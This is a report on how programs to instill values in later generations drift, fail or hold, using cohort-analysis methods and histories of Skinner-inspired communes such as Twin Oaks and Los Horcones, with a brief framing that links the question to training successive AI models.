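# Deliberate attempts to engineer the values of successors: how they drifted, failed or held, and what they suggest for AI

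## What it means to engineer successors' values, and how drift is measured

Some groups try to decide what their later members will value. The founders of a commune write a code of conduct and raise children by it. A government draws up a syllabus of the loyalties and virtues that teachers must instill. Both choose values for people who had no say, and the question is what those people value ten or fifty years later.

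Attempts to engineer successors' values sometimes succeed. In an overview of language and cultural policies in schools, Fouka (2023) lists some that made a population more alike, in nineteenth-century France and twentieth-century Catalonia. Other policies had no effect, and a few provoked a backlash, including the attempt to Germanize pupils in Prussia.

AI developers face a similar question, because a company that writes down the values it wants in a model must train each later model toward them. Older models also help train newer ones, so a fault in one model's values could pass to the next.

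In this report, a successor is someone who joins or grows up in a group after its founders, or an AI model that replaces an earlier one. An invented farming village whose founders want all earnings to go into a shared fund will illustrate the other terms.

- Value engineering is a planned program to give later members of a group values chosen in advance. The founders put the common purse into a charter and have the village school teach it.
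- Drift is change over time in the values people hold, away from those the program aimed at. Thirty years on, most villagers think that whoever works longer should keep more.
- Reinterpretation keeps a program's words or rituals while changing what people take them to require. The villagers still recite the charter, but they now read "earnings" to mean farm earnings only.
- Capture is the use of a program, by those who run it, for ends other than its stated ones. The treasurer has the school teach that asking to see the accounts is disloyal to the purse.
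- Backfire is a program's strengthening of the attitude or behavior that its makers meant to weaken. Children who had to hand over their birthday money grow up more possessive than children in the next village.
- Outward compliance means performing the expected words and acts without holding the values behind them. A villager pays into the purse every month and keeps a second account in town.

Several of these can occur in one village at once, and outward compliance tends to hide the others. Reinterpretation is not always a loss, because a rule about sharing the harvest has to mean something new once nobody farms.

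### Three failures that look alike

Suppose a survey finds, forty years after the founding, that half the villagers reject the common purse. Perhaps the school never convinced its pupils, who recited the charter but believed their parents instead. Perhaps it convinced them at sixteen, but their conviction had faded by thirty. Or perhaps the village council rewrote the charter in year twenty to allow private savings, and the school then taught the new charter with complete success.

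These histories produce the same survey result but have different remedies: better teaching, support that continues into adult life, or a rule about who may edit the charter. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to measure the successors' values when the teaching ends and again years later, and needs a record of what the teachers were aiming for between the two measurements.

Education researchers often have the two measurements, and they find that effects fade a great deal. In *Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills*, Hart, Bailey and colleagues pooled 86 randomized trials of programs for children and adolescents, with 56,662 participants. Each trial tested its participants when the program ended and at least once afterwards. Effects on both social-emotional and cognitive skills faded. *Timing Matters*, an article on reading progress, reports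 from a broad meta-analysis of this kind that 45 percent of the initial effect on cognitive skills carried over to a follow-up 6 to 12 months later, and 18 percent to a follow-up after one to two years. Hart and colleagues also found a small gain at follow-up that the initial effect did not predict, so the loss is not quite as steep as these rates alone imply.

Bailey, Watts and Hart (2026) looked for program features that make effects last. Only the size of the effect at the end of a program strongly and consistently predicted the effect that remained in the next two years. The skills a program targeted and the way it worked added almost nothing to the prediction. Because these programs targeted skills and many were short, the findings can't be used to estimate how fast a communist or a communard loses faith. But they are a reason not to treat a good result at the end of a program as proof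 of a lasting one.

### Surveys of successive cohorts

For whole countries, much of the evidence comes from surveys that compare cohorts, meaning people born or schooled in the same years. A value can be less common in younger cohorts than in older ones even if the program isn't losing influence, for a reason sociologists have argued over for decades.

Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, distinguish three sources of change. Age effects come with growing older, period effects come from the events of particular years, and cohort effects come from the replacement of older cohorts by younger ones with different characteristics. *Mental health over the life course* repeats a much-quoted illustration in which two colleagues discuss why they are tired. The senior one blames getting old (age), the junior one blames a bad year for business (period), and the senior one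 then says that young people these days are quick to whine (cohort).

Suppose a country's schools teach loyalty to the state. Two surveys, twenty years apart, record the percentage of people who say they are loyal.

| Age when asked | 1980 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 | 60 |
| 40 | 80 | 70 |

One reading is that the schools are getting worse at instilling loyalty. On this reading, 80 percent of people born in 1940 became loyal, compared with 70 percent of those born in 1960 and 60 percent of those born in 1980. No one changed their mind as an adult, so the whole decline is a cohort effect.

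Another reading is that the schools are as good as they ever were. Loyalty rises by 10 points between the ages of twenty and forty, perhaps because people with houses and children come to like order. Over the same two decades, a long recession lowers loyalty by 10 points at every age. This account also fits all four numbers in the table. It implies the same figures for 2020, 50 percent among twenty-year-olds and 60 percent among forty-year-olds, so a third survey would not show which account is right if the trends held.

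The trouble is that age equals the year of the survey minus the year of birth. Anyone who fixes two of these has fixed the third. Bell (2020), in *Age Period Cohort analysis*, remarks that only a technology for changing people's ages, or a time machine, could break the link. For straight-line trends, Fosse and Winship write the ambiguity like this:

α* = α + ν,  π* = π − ν,  γ* = γ + ν

Here α, π and γ are the true slopes for age, period and cohort, the starred letters are another set of slopes that fits the data equally well, and ν can be any number. In the invented country, the failing-schools account has slopes of 0, 0 and −10 per twenty years. Setting ν to 10 changes them to 10, −10 and 0, which is the recession account. A single survey gives only α − γ, which is 10 on both accounts, and following one cohort through life gives only α + π, which is 0 on both.

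The same puzzle arises with real data. Gelman (2009), in *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses*, discusses a 2006 chart of American party identification by age, in which the young leaned strongly Democratic and the middle-aged less so. The popularity of the president when voters were young might have had a lasting effect on their party identification. Voters might also move toward the Republicans in middle age and back later, or 2006 might have been an unusual year.

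The effects of age, period and cohort can be partly separated. Only the straight-line part of their trends is ambiguous, so a sudden break can still be detected. If one cohort is 15 points above or below both of its neighbors, no steady trend in age or period can explain the gap.

The other solution is to make an assumption about one of the three effects, usually that adults rarely change their values permanently. Vaisey and Kiley (2021) tested this in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, using 536 sets of answers from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that put the same questions to the same adults three times. A model in which each person has a settled disposition and strays from it only briefly fit better in 71 percent of the sets. A model of lasting change fit better in 16 percent, and the rest were inconclusive. Lasting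 change appeared most often in religious behavior such as churchgoing and in social behavior such as going to a bar, both of which people do in company.

If that holds generally, differences between cohorts mostly reflect when people grew up, and a program has to reach people early enough to form the disposition, because the effects of a later push would wear off. But Vaisey and Kiley used panels that span only about four years, and they note that major public events do seem to change minds durably. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which uses six much longer panels, cites growing evidence that values shift after major life transitions. The assumption is reasonable for Americans in an ordinary four-year stretch but poor for people who lived through a lost war or the collapse of their state, as the subjects of several of the best-known programs did.

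### Reforms, trials and written records

A reform with a firm starting date allows a cleaner comparison because the pupils on either side of the date are almost the same age. In *Long-lasting effects of indoctrination in school*, Costa-Font, García Hombrados and Nicińska (2024) studied a Polish reform of the mid-1950s that removed political indoctrination from schools without changing the rest of the curriculum. Cut-off birth dates for enrolment determined how much indoctrination each child received. The researchers measured schooling and labor force participation, so their results are better evidence of how indoctrination affected people's lives than of whether people believed it.

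Yuchtman (2023) warns that students who get a new curriculum also live under different social, political and economic conditions from earlier cohorts. One remedy is to study a reform that reaches different places at different times. *Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses one from China, where provinces introduced new textbooks between 2004 and 2010. Two students could therefore start high school in the same year, live through the same national events and study different books. The survey, summarized in VoxEU's *Curriculum and ideology*, covered nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University. It found shifts in many attitudes, which is good evidence that the new curriculum had an effect. But the respondents were an elite group, and they had left school too recently for the survey to provide strong evidence about whether the effect lasts.

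People's behavior can reveal more about their values than their answers to a questionnaire. *Backlash*, a study of the American states that barred German from their schools after the First World War, traced what the affected children did as adults. They were less likely to volunteer in the Second World War, more likely to marry within their ethnic group, and more likely to give their own children decidedly German names. The laws were meant to weaken their attachment to German identity, so the study measured a policy backfiring.

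Randomized trials avoid confusing the effects of age, period and cohort, because both groups are the same age in the same year. The control group shows what would have happened without the program, so once the two groups score the same, the treated pupils are where they would have been anyway. Bailey and colleagues therefore reject the view that these pupils lose nothing and the others merely catch up. Their argument assumes that the program doesn't affect the control group, which it could if treated children talk to the others. They cite an analysis of programs that raised IQ, in which the treated children's scores fell afterwards and the control children's did not rise, so spillover was probably not the main cause of the fading there. Spillover might matter more for values, which spread by talk and example.

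Trials cover fewer kinds of cases and shorter periods than the histories do, because nobody assigns countries or communes at random and researchers seldom follow pupils into adulthood. Longer follow-ups can show that a program still has some effects after others have faded. The Perry Preschool Project, which ran in Michigan in the 1960s, raised children's IQ scores for only a few years, yet its participants went on to earn more and commit fewer crimes. Across 29 programs with adult follow-ups, Bailey and colleagues found an average benefit of about 0.05 standard deviations, which is small but above zero.

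None of these methods can show why an official rewrote a textbook. The evidence for capture and reinterpretation is mostly memoirs, minutes and internal reports, written by people with interests of their own. People who left a commune in anger write different memoirs from people who stayed. An official whose career depends on a program has reason to report success, or to report a crisis that only a larger budget can solve. Admissions that hurt the person making them deserve more weight. A ministry's confidential complaint that pupils only recite is better evidence than anything it publishes about their devotion.

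### Answers given under a dictatorship

Several of the largest programs were run by governments that punished dissent. People living under these governments had reason to give the approved answers to a questionnaire about loyalty, even if they were promised anonymity. The economist Timur Kuran called this kind of outward compliance "preference falsification". It can make a program look successful in a survey when respondents were only being cautious.

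Researchers try to get around the problem with list experiments. They give one group three harmless statements and ask how many each person agrees with, without asking which. A second group gets the same three statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the leader." If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.4, then about 60 percent agree with the sensitive statement, and no one has had to say whether they do. In China this method has produced much lower support for the Communist Party than direct questions do. In Russia the gap has been far smaller.

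The size of the distortion varies, and some evidence suggests that it is often modest. *In search of self-censorship* compares how often people skip survey questions about their government. In many authoritarian countries they skip no more often than people in democracies, which casts doubt on the idea that whole populations are hiding hatred of their rulers. This is only partly reassuring, because a frightened person may find it safer to answer "yes" than to leave a blank. The same study found more self-censorship in countries where no one may compete in elections for the top office. Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and East Germany were all such countries, so professions of belief made there are weak evidence of what people believed. Answers given after such a regime has fallen may instead understate past belief, because few people like to recall that they believed.

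### The choice of cases

This report counts a program as a case if its makers stated the values they wanted successors to hold, the successors did not write that statement, and enough evidence survives to compare the aim with the result. The cases include communes built on behaviorism (the school of psychology that explains conduct by its consequences), an imperial edict on education in Japan, and character lessons in American classrooms.

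The requirement of usable evidence is the one most likely to mislead. If fifty of a hundred programs hold and fifty fail, but historians write up forty of the failures and only ten of the successes, a reader will find four failures for every success and conclude that such programs rarely work. Historians may well cover failures more, because a collapsed regime leaves open archives and witnesses who are free to talk, while a successful program attracts less notice and few people investigate why its values lasted. Among small communes, however, the surviving records favor the ones that lasted, because those that broke up within a year or two often left no newsletter behind.

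Including cases where the values held, as well as cases where they did not, partly corrects for this, but the collection is still not a fair sample. Studying the cases closely can show how values drift and what has kept them in place, though we can't use the share that failed to estimate how often such programs fail.

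## Twin Oaks, Lake Village and Dandelion: behaviorist communities that gave up behaviorism

In 1948 the American psychologist B. F. Skinner published *Walden Two*, a novel about a farming community of a thousand people whose founder had used experimental psychology to design its work, government and child-rearing. It sold slowly until the 1960s, when it became a best-seller and some readers decided to build communities like it. The novel inspired about three dozen, according to the book supplier Woodslane. Twin Oaks in Virginia, Lake Village in Michigan and Dandelion in Ontario were among the best known, and in all three the members stopped trying to live by Skinner's psychology. Twin Oaks, which still has about a hundred residents, gave up most of the novel's methods but kept several of its values. Its residents share their income and count their working hours.

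### What Skinner proposed

Reinforcement is a consequence that makes the behavior before it more likely to recur. Suppose a boy tidies his room and his mother praises him. The praise was a reinforcer only if he tidies more often from then on, so a parent who wants to use reinforcement properly has to count how often he tidies before and after. Behavior that stops bringing its reinforcer usually becomes rarer, which psychologists call extinction. This is why behaviorists advise parents to ignore a tantrum. Scolding gives the child attention, which may be what keeps the tantrums going.

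Skinner believed that every society controls its members' behavior, mostly by punishing them or threatening to, and that this kind of control breeds resentment. In *Walden Two* he imagined a community that replaced nearly all punishment and threats with praise, recognition and pleasant activities. Real groups tried to copy four of its features.

- A small board of planners makes policy, and managers run the dairy, the gardens and so on. The other members are content to leave government to them.
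- Everyone owes the community a fixed number of labor credits, and unpleasant jobs earn them faster. An hour of cleaning sewers brings one and a half credits and an hour in the flower garden a tenth of one, so four credits take less than three hours in the sewers or forty among the flowers. The average working day is four hours.
- Specialists raise the children together and train them in self-control.
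- Members treat every custom as an experiment and change whatever works badly.

Deborah Altus, who once lived in a student house inspired by Walden Two, argues in the magazine Communities (1999) that Skinner cared far more about constant experiment than about any particular practice. If she is right, a community that tried planners and replaced them because they caused trouble was following the novel, and giving up on experiments altogether was the more serious departure from it.

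The system was supposed to produce cooperation, peace and equality. Twin Oaks' founders wanted the same things, and they openly wanted to change people as well as social arrangements. An early statement in the Foundation for Intentional Community's *Fifty Years of Commune Life* promises "a new kind of human" who understands that people do better by cooperating than by competing.

### Planners and labor credits at Twin Oaks

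In 1967 Kat Kinkade, a legal secretary and single mother in her thirties, bought a Virginia farm with seven other people. They knew little psychology. Hilke Kuhlmann, a German doctoral student who lived in several of the communities and surveyed them for *Communities* magazine, reports that the founders adopted everything they could use from B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, beginning with planners, managers and labor credits.

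Within a few months, the other members resented the three planners for meeting in private. The planners opened their meetings, but the complaints continued, and one of the founders attempted a coup to become a planner. Kinkade, herself a planner, remembered asking people which decisions they would have made differently. They couldn't name any. They said the decisions were fine but they wanted to take part in making them. By the early 1970s the planners had become facilitators, who helped the members decide instead of deciding for them. In 1999 Kinkade still listed the "Planner-Manager system" among the most obvious traces of the novel at Twin Oaks. This was a mild and open form of reinterpretation, in which the title outlasted the powers that Skinner gave it.

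Variable labor credits lasted until about 1976. GEO's *Working on the Good Life at Twin Oaks Community* (2001) gives a member's account of what went wrong. At first the whole group decided which jobs deserved extra credit. Since a high rating meant shorter hours, members argued over whose job was the hardest. They then let each person rate jobs by personal preference. Two people canning tomatoes side by side could now earn different amounts of credit, and nobody thought that was fair either. The new method also gave people a reason to exaggerate how much they disliked a job.

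Kuhlmann also describes inflation. At one point members had to raise the credit for dishwashing so far that they ran short of workers for other jobs. Suppose ten people have 400 hours of work to do each week, including 20 hours of dishwashing. At one credit an hour, each person owes 40 credits. Nobody wants to wash dishes, so the group raises the rate for that job to three credits an hour. The same 400 hours now yield 440 credits, so each person must owe 44 or some of the work will go undone. A gardener who never washes dishes has to work four more hours a week for the same standing. This makes gardening less attractive, and the gardeners will soon ask for a higher rate too.

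Kat Kinkade later concluded that Skinner had misunderstood people's preferences, because every job appeals to some people but not others. Some members would rather rake sludge at the sewage plant than sit through a three-hour meeting, so no single rate for a job can be right for everyone.

The members settled on one credit for one hour of any work. They made everyone take turns washing dishes, and if nobody will do some other job, the community finds a different way to do it or leaves it undone. Childcare is the exception. It earns only partial credit because a child needs care 24 hours a day, and at full credit the community could have supported only one or two children.

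Kuhlmann judges that the flat rate "all but erased" behavior modification from the work system. The credits could still reward people for working, but they no longer drew anyone toward one job over another. A stricter version of Skinner's equality replaced his incentives. Shortly before 2001 a few members proposed extra credit for people who took on managers' responsibilities, but most of the community seemed to prefer equal credit.

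### The children's house

For about five years Twin Oaks had almost no children. According to Time's 1971 article *Twin Oaks*, members couldn't spare the labor and had no room for a nursery. They also thought the adults should learn "appropriate" behavior first, so they wouldn't pass on bad habits. Around 1973 they went ahead and put up a children's building, which they named Degania after a kibbutz (an Israeli collective settlement). They gave young members a crash course in childcare and set up shifts around the clock. They called the caregivers metas, a kibbutz term, and discouraged parents from playing a large part.

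Lee Ann Kinkade, Kat's granddaughter, was one of the first babies. She described her childhood to Kuhlmann for Communities when she was 25. Seven or eight children slept in one room at Degania in 1978, when she was about five, and until that age they hardly mixed with the rest of the community. They got up at nine, had breakfast and then lessons, and after lunch had a nap and free play. The lessons followed the Montessori method, in which children work at their own pace with specially designed materials, because the teacher, Justin, happened to have trained in it and not because of Skinner's ideas.

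Each evening from six to nine, every child spent time with one adult, called a "primary", who might or might not be a parent. Lee Ann remembered having as many as five primaries in a week. An adult slept in the building, but the shift began after the children were asleep, so a child who woke frightened didn't know who was there. She would call out "Night meta!" and someone would come.

The metas avoided punishment. They used time-outs and said "Not okay" instead of "No", though the children understood that it meant "No". One boy discovered that if he screamed, Lee Ann, a child who was very sensitive to high-pitched noise, would burst into tears and throw herself on the floor. The metas decided to comfort her, tell him "Not okay" and otherwise ignore his screaming. This had little effect, because ignoring a behavior can extinguish it only if the person ignoring it was supplying the reinforcement,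 and the boy's reward was watching Lee Ann's reaction.

She had been told of a harsher use of the method. As a baby she cried a lot, partly from colic and partly from cerebral palsy, and the metas responded by reinforcing only "alert and happy behavior". She couldn't remember this and didn't like to think about how it must have felt.

By her account, though, the worst part was how often people left. All of her original caregivers had left by the time she was five. To a child, she said, it was as if they had died, and she came to fear that "the people you love are always going to go away". Her mother had decided at twenty to have a baby for the community, found it unbearable to hand her over, and left when Lee Ann was eighteen months old. Her mother came back when Lee Ann's father, who had lost faith in the program, was about to leave too.

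This account comes from one person, who was recalling early childhood and repeating some things that adults told her later. She considered her case extreme, because her mother would not otherwise have chosen to have children. She also said that the steady praise had been good for her self-esteem, that she never went without food or hugs, and that she used some reinforcement herself as a teacher. A girl who grew up with her, and who also wasn't close to her own mother, told her she remembered "being fine".

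Her account of the caregivers is easy to believe, however, because adults left Twin Oaks at a high rate. Time put turnover at close to 70 percent in the year before its article. In a 1985 essay on these communities, reprinted in the Journal of Behaviorology (2022), the behaviorist Stephen Ledoux wrote that many members left after four or five years. Even if only a fifth of the adults had left each year, about a third of a child's first caregivers would have remained by the time she was five, and if half had left each year, 3 percent would have remained.

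Turnover also made it hard to apply any method consistently, and reinforcement works best when the same act brings the same result. Like children in ordinary families, Lee Ann knew which adults would allow her a cookie and which would refuse, but she had many more metas to choose from, and the group kept changing. She remembered them as about 22 years old, idealistic, and unequal in skill.

Kuhlmann dates the program from about 1973 to 1984, while Lee Ann said it disintegrated after 1978. Parts of it carried on under other rules. According to the communal-living newsletter C.A.L.L. (2013), Twin Oaks still had primaries, and children learned at home. Would-be parents needed two years' membership, good experience as a primary and the community's permission, which it rarely refused. Nobody seems to have compared the values of the Degania children with those of children raised elsewhere, so the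 program's effect on their values is unknown.

### Lake Village and Dandelion

Lake Village had the expertise that Twin Oaks lacked. Its central figure was Roger Ulrich, a psychology professor who had helped draw many behaviorists to his university department. He and some students ran a preschool for disadvantaged children, and reinforcement worked so well there that they wanted to organize a whole community around it. They moved in together in 1971.

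A struggle for power began almost before they had moved. Ulrich was in charge at the university and the preschool, and the others wondered whether he would live with them as an equal. They also couldn't agree on which behaviors to reinforce. At the preschool the adults had chosen the goals for the children, but in the community everyone was both experimenter and subject. Ulrich found that some methods became "far less practical and far less attractive" once the experimenter was a subject too. Within months the group had dropped the planners and the idea of a planned society. He later wrote that if he had proposed a system for monitoring and reinforcing everyone's social behavior, the others would have laughed him out of the house. Kuhlmann writes that the community then became a hippie hangout with wild parties and plenty of drugs. In 1999 Ulrich lived there with his wife and four or five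 others.

By contrast, Dandelion, which five people started in 1975, used behaviorist methods for a while. Richie Graham, a psychology graduate who joined in 1977, described them in Communities magazine. Members put up an "I Like It!" sheet where they wrote what they appreciated in one another's behavior. They stopped saying "should" and "ought". When two members asked for help to quit smoking, the group hung a poster in the outhouse listing the drawbacks of smoking and the benefits of stopping. The two could smoke only there, and only after reading both lists aloud.

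Graham then visited Los Horcones, a behaviorist community in Mexico, and noticed how specific its rules were. Dandelion's code required members to clean up after themselves, which each of them could interpret to suit himself, while the code at Los Horcones required them to put the butter back in the fridge and wipe the table after use. When he came home, Dandelion's members rewrote their code with similarly specific rules, and it grew from one page to twenty. They met every night to report what they had observed that day.

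A code as exact as this is hard to reinterpret, but it needs people who want to follow it. Graham wrote for a behaviorist journal, gave conference papers and invited his behaviorist friends to visit. He believes he was the last behaviorist to join. Dandelion was poor, remote, vegetarian and non-smoking, and it never had more than two or three dozen members. By the early 1980s all five founders had left, and nobody really replaced them.

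### Why they gave it up

Kuhlmann's explanation is that people resent control, however kindly it is meant, and will not let experts govern them. According to Woodslane's description of *Living Walden Two*, the book that grew out of her research, nearly everyone wanted to be a guide and hardly anyone would be guided. The early quarrels at Twin Oaks and Lake Village support her explanation. The critics at Twin Oaks had no complaint about the decisions themselves, so better decisions would not have satisfied them.

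But Kuhlmann's explanation accounts better for the loss of the planners than for the loss of behaviorism. Dandelion's members made most decisions by consensus but still adopted a twenty-page behavior code and nightly meetings. People can reject expert rule and still use reinforcement on themselves. Kuhlmann partly concedes this when she writes that the communities never really tested positive reinforcement, because the fight over control came first. *Review of Living Walden Two* (Rakos, 2006) reports a broader conclusion from the finished book, that both individual and contextual factors undermined most of the communities.

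Kat Kinkade gave a simpler explanation in 1999, writing that Twin Oaks "never tried very hard to be a behaviorist community". She said the founders knew little about behaviorism and spent all their energy keeping the place solvent. Skinner's four-hour workday had left out most of the work of earning a living. By her figures, members spent over a third of their working time earning the half a million dollars a year that Twin Oaks needed to keep fewer than a hundred people at an income below the poverty line.

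The 1971 reporting does not quite fit her memory. Time reported that members ignored anyone who got angry or made demands, and applauded those who cooperated. They put up signs naming whoever had cleaned a room. Smokers trying to quit moved their cigarettes to less and less convenient places and received congratulations for each day without tobacco. The members were certainly trying to apply behaviorism, but they may not have been experimenting, since the article mentions no counts of whether anger or demands became rarer. By her granddaughter's account, Kat was also the main proponent of the Skinnerian nursery, which is hard to reconcile with her memory that they never got around to behaviorism. Her version also lets her keep some faith in the method by treating it as untried rather than failed.

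Lake Village is a bigger problem for her explanation. If ignorance had been the main obstacle, the professor and his students should have lasted longer than the amateurs, but they gave up sooner. Behaviorists answer that the necessary expertise didn't exist. Detrich (2023), in *Living in the Real World*, points out that Skinner said little about the actual systems of reward in his community and later admitted that he had been guessing. The science he founded dealt with individuals, and researchers had hardly studied what happens when even two people's rewards depend on each other, let alone fifty people's. The screaming boy at Degania was a small example of such dependence. Detrich's point explains why the techniques disappointed people, but not why so few of them kept looking for better ones.

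The third explanation is that newcomers with other aims quickly outnumbered the founders. Mother Earth News' *Communal Living at Twin Oaks* reported 13 members in the third year, along with five or six visitors from what it called a never-ending stream. By 1971 there were 35 members, at most eight of them founders. Many newcomers were hippies, and Keenan Dakota of Twin Oaks recalls in BackStory's *Segment from Heaven on Earth* that many of them were disappointed to find so much structure and hard work. Kuhlmann writes that by the mid-1970s people were coming for new-age ideas and free love, and that many of them knew *Walden Two* only as a title they had heard somewhere.

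Kat Kinkade remembered that newcomers' attempts to steer Twin Oaks elsewhere failed in the first years and had more success later. They failed at first because the founders agreed on what they were building and refused to give it up. One reason this changed is that experienced members kept leaving, with the competent often the first to go, and behaviorism itself may have helped drive some of them out. A psychologist at Twin Oaks told Time that competent members tended to make demands, and that the community had to refuse big ultimatums because it couldn't risk reinforcing them.

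Ledoux describes how such losses can lead to more losses. New members usually formed a majority and wanted to keep pioneering and expanding, while longtime members wanted indoor comforts and some progress, and left when they saw none. Kat Kinkade wrote in 1982, in a passage Ledoux quotes in the Journal of Behaviorology, that as soon as one group began to understand why things had to be a certain way, another arrived with "the same old demands". Members of various communities proposed keeping veterans by giving them larger allowances, better rooms, or even one vote for each year of membership. Each proposal would have kept experienced members by making the community somewhat less equal.

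Recruitment cannot explain the earliest changes, because latecomers did not cause them. The planners at Twin Oaks were in trouble within months, and a founder led the attempted coup. At Lake Village the founding group dropped planning in its first months. Kuhlmann explains these changes better. Variable credits failed mainly because they were unworkable. Recruitment best explains the slower change, over the 1970s, from a community in which people at least tried to reinforce cooperation to one in which few had read the novel. Much of that drift came from people who had never believed in behaviorism replacing those who had. Some of the original believers also changed their minds, and in 1999 Kat Kinkade called her essay on the novel "a sort of funeral oration".

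### What lasted

The Wilson Quarterly's *Skinner's Utopia*, a review of Kuhlmann's book, suggests that the surviving communities succeeded almost in proportion to how far they had moved from Skinner's blueprint. But Lake Village had moved as far as any of them, and it dwindled to a household of six or seven. Twin Oaks, unlike Lake Village, had working institutions that members kept after they stopped believing in the theory behind them.

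The most important was labor accounting. A Twin Oaks member named Valerie told C.A.L.L. (2017) that the strong, centralized labor system was one of the main reasons the community had lasted so long. Each week one member matches everyone's labor sheet against the list of jobs. Members report their own hours on trust. In 2001 each owed 45.5 hours a week, including cooking, cleaning and childcare. Communes with quite different aims borrowed the system in the 1970s because it divided work without needing a strong leader or a common creed.

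Equality and nonviolence lasted too. Kat Kinkade thought Twin Oaks held to a stricter standard of fairness than the community in the novel. Kuhlmann found that most of the communities still preferred praise to punishment, and that none of the disappointed founders had tried to force their plan on unwilling members. A little of the vocabulary also survived, and Kinkade still often heard people say "Let's not reinforce that" at Twin Oaks in the 1990s.

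Today Twin Oaks has around 85 adults and 15 children, and its website lists cooperation, sharing, egalitarianism, income-sharing and nonviolence among the values it has held since 1967. The Foundation for Intentional Community's directory entry, *Twin Oaks Intentional Community*, adds ecology. In another self-description, reproduced in a web profile called *Twin Oaks*, the community says that Skinner's novel was its original inspiration but is "now just one of the many influences" on it. Such statements are weak evidence on their own, but members also pool their incomes and have turned down extra credit for managers, and both choices require some members to give something up.

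The survival of equality at Twin Oaks doesn't show that the community taught it to its successors. Most of them arrived as adults, and someone who dislikes sharing is unlikely to join an income-sharing commune or stay long. Many young people looking for a commune around 1970 already believed in equality and nonviolence, but very few believed in planners and schedules of reinforcement, and the community never found a reliable way to persuade the rest.

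## Los Horcones and Sunflower House: behaviorist communities that kept their system

Los Horcones ("the pillars"), a small community in northern Mexico, was raising children by behaviorism while Twin Oaks and its imitators were giving it up. It began in October 1973 on the edge of Hermosillo, the capital of Sonora. According to its own history, its seven founders all came from a local school for children with developmental disabilities, where reinforcement had worked so well with the pupils that the staff wondered whether it could improve their own lives. Members were still living by the idea 26 years later, although Lake Village, which began in much the same way, had dropped it within months.

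Students in Lawrence, Kansas, kept a more modest behaviorist system going for even longer at Sunflower House, a housing cooperative whose residents changed constantly.

### How Los Horcones worked

The founders wanted cooperation, equality, sharing and nonviolence, much as the founders of Twin Oaks did, but unlike Twin Oaks's founders, they tried to define each value as something an observer could record. When they compared forms of government, for example, they defined cooperation as taking part in decisions and equality as equal access to political power (Los Horcones, 1989, *Personalized Government*). They wrote the conduct they expected into a behavior code, which they could change only if everyone agreed. The code specified how people should act in meetings, and members recorded how well they followed it.

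Such definitions make reinterpretation harder, because anyone who wants equality to mean something else has to propose a new rule. They can also miss much of what people mean by a value. For example, a group could give everyone an equal say in every decision and still do whatever one respected man suggested.

Every new member had to study the principles of behavior. Linda, one of the founders, gave two reasons to Paul Chance, a writer on behavior science who visited in 1989 and wrote about the visit in *Communities*. She said the knowledge helped people get along, and that if only a few members had it, they would have too much power.

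Members also experimented on themselves. Charts of their efforts covered a wall of the central office. One woman was counting her feelings of jealousy to find out what provoked them, and someone else was trying to speak up more often in meetings. Members chose these changes themselves, which is easier to accept than having a neighbor record your behavior.

*Walden Two and Social Change* (Comunidad Los Horcones, 1989) describes what the members would have done if they had copied the usual research of the time. They would have rewarded cooperation with sweets, money or tokens, timed one another with stopwatches, and perhaps withdrawn dining privileges from the uncooperative. They were "quite sure" that the community would not have survived this. They preferred natural consequences, which follow from the act itself, because behavior that these maintain needs no further management. For example,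 instead of giving extra credit for a dull job, they might have two people do it together so that they could chat.

Their government changed several times. They started with two planners, who consulted everyone before any important decision and gradually lost the power to make the final decision. In 1977 the members switched to majority voting. People on the losing side said things like "They decided that, not me" and put little effort into projects they had opposed, some of which could not succeed without them. Some members began voting for proposals because of who had made them. They dropped majority voting after a year, tried several other arrangements, and from 1982 decided by consensus, so that a single objector could stop a proposal. By 1987 they had divided the running of the community into 61 areas, from beekeeping to adult behavior. Any member could volunteer to coordinate an area,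 and coordinators had to teach their skills to others so that nobody could use expertise to coerce the group.

The members reported that participation in decisions was highest under consensus. That is close to true by definition when nobody can be outvoted, so it is weak evidence that consensus worked better. They had also agreed to defer to experience when in doubt, which gave the founders an advantage. But they stayed interested in behaviorism after losing their planners. They treated the failure as the result of an experiment and tried something else. Deborah Altus thinks this is what Skinner had wanted.

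### The founders' children

The children of Los Horcones slept in a children's house with a trained caregiver, as children at Twin Oaks did in the 1970s. Every adult counted as a "behavioral parent", a term the members coined for anyone who helped raise the children. The adults studied child-rearing and agreed on which behaviors to encourage. If a child was very shy, the caregivers might ask everyone to praise the child for speaking up in a group discussion, and they kept records to see whether this worked. Lee Ann Kinkade had no such consistency at Twin Oaks. The children of Los Horcones also had their own parents around all day. Some behavioral parents left, but four of the seven founders were still there in 1999.

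Toys and clothes belonged to everyone. Juan Robinson-Bustamente, the eldest of the children, told Communities that they learned to say "the puzzle I am using" instead of "my puzzle", and that when they were small they sometimes said "the hand I use".

Altus, who interviewed him in 1999, pointed out that the second generation in communes is often less committed than the first. "We are as committed to the community as our parents," he replied, adding that they all wanted to live there. Another visitor, the behaviorist Richard Malott, found four children of one founding couple and three of another living there, along with two grandchildren (*Saving the World with Behavioral Comunitarianism*, 1999). Carolina, who was 16, had just spent a semester at a high school in France. She had liked it but preferred Los Horcones.

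Malott also tested what four of the sons believed. One of the community's main objectives was to eliminate aversive control, which includes punishment and threats. Malott thought this was nonsense, since even a deadline works by threatening a loss, and he argued with them about it over dinner. They knew the theory well and defended the community's position, but eventually conceded that life at Los Horcones depended on some aversive control. This suggests that they were doing more than complying outwardly, because people who have only learned to recite a doctrine have little reason to follow an argument against it. However, Malott was a friendly witness, since he shared the family's profession and was their guest for at least eight days.

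There is little later evidence. In the spring of 1999, according to Los Horcones' *Up-date Information* (1999), the members were planning to travel to Europe together and start a second community in Spain. The community was still small in 2009, when *Conductismo radical, utopías y prácticas gubernamentales* (Ferreira, Machado and Hautequestt, 2022) puts its population at eighteen, including three guests. The Global Ecovillage Network's undated directory entry, *Comunidad Los Horcones*, lists six current members.

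The entry doesn't identify the six. There were seven children, so if the figure is right and covers everyone, at least one of them no longer belongs, and more than one if the six include a founder or grandchild. Nobody seems to have published an account of where they went or what they now believe. Membership alone doesn't show whether someone kept the commune's values, because people may leave for a job or a marriage and still hold most of them, or stay to look after their parents after losing them.

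### Why the values lasted as long as they did

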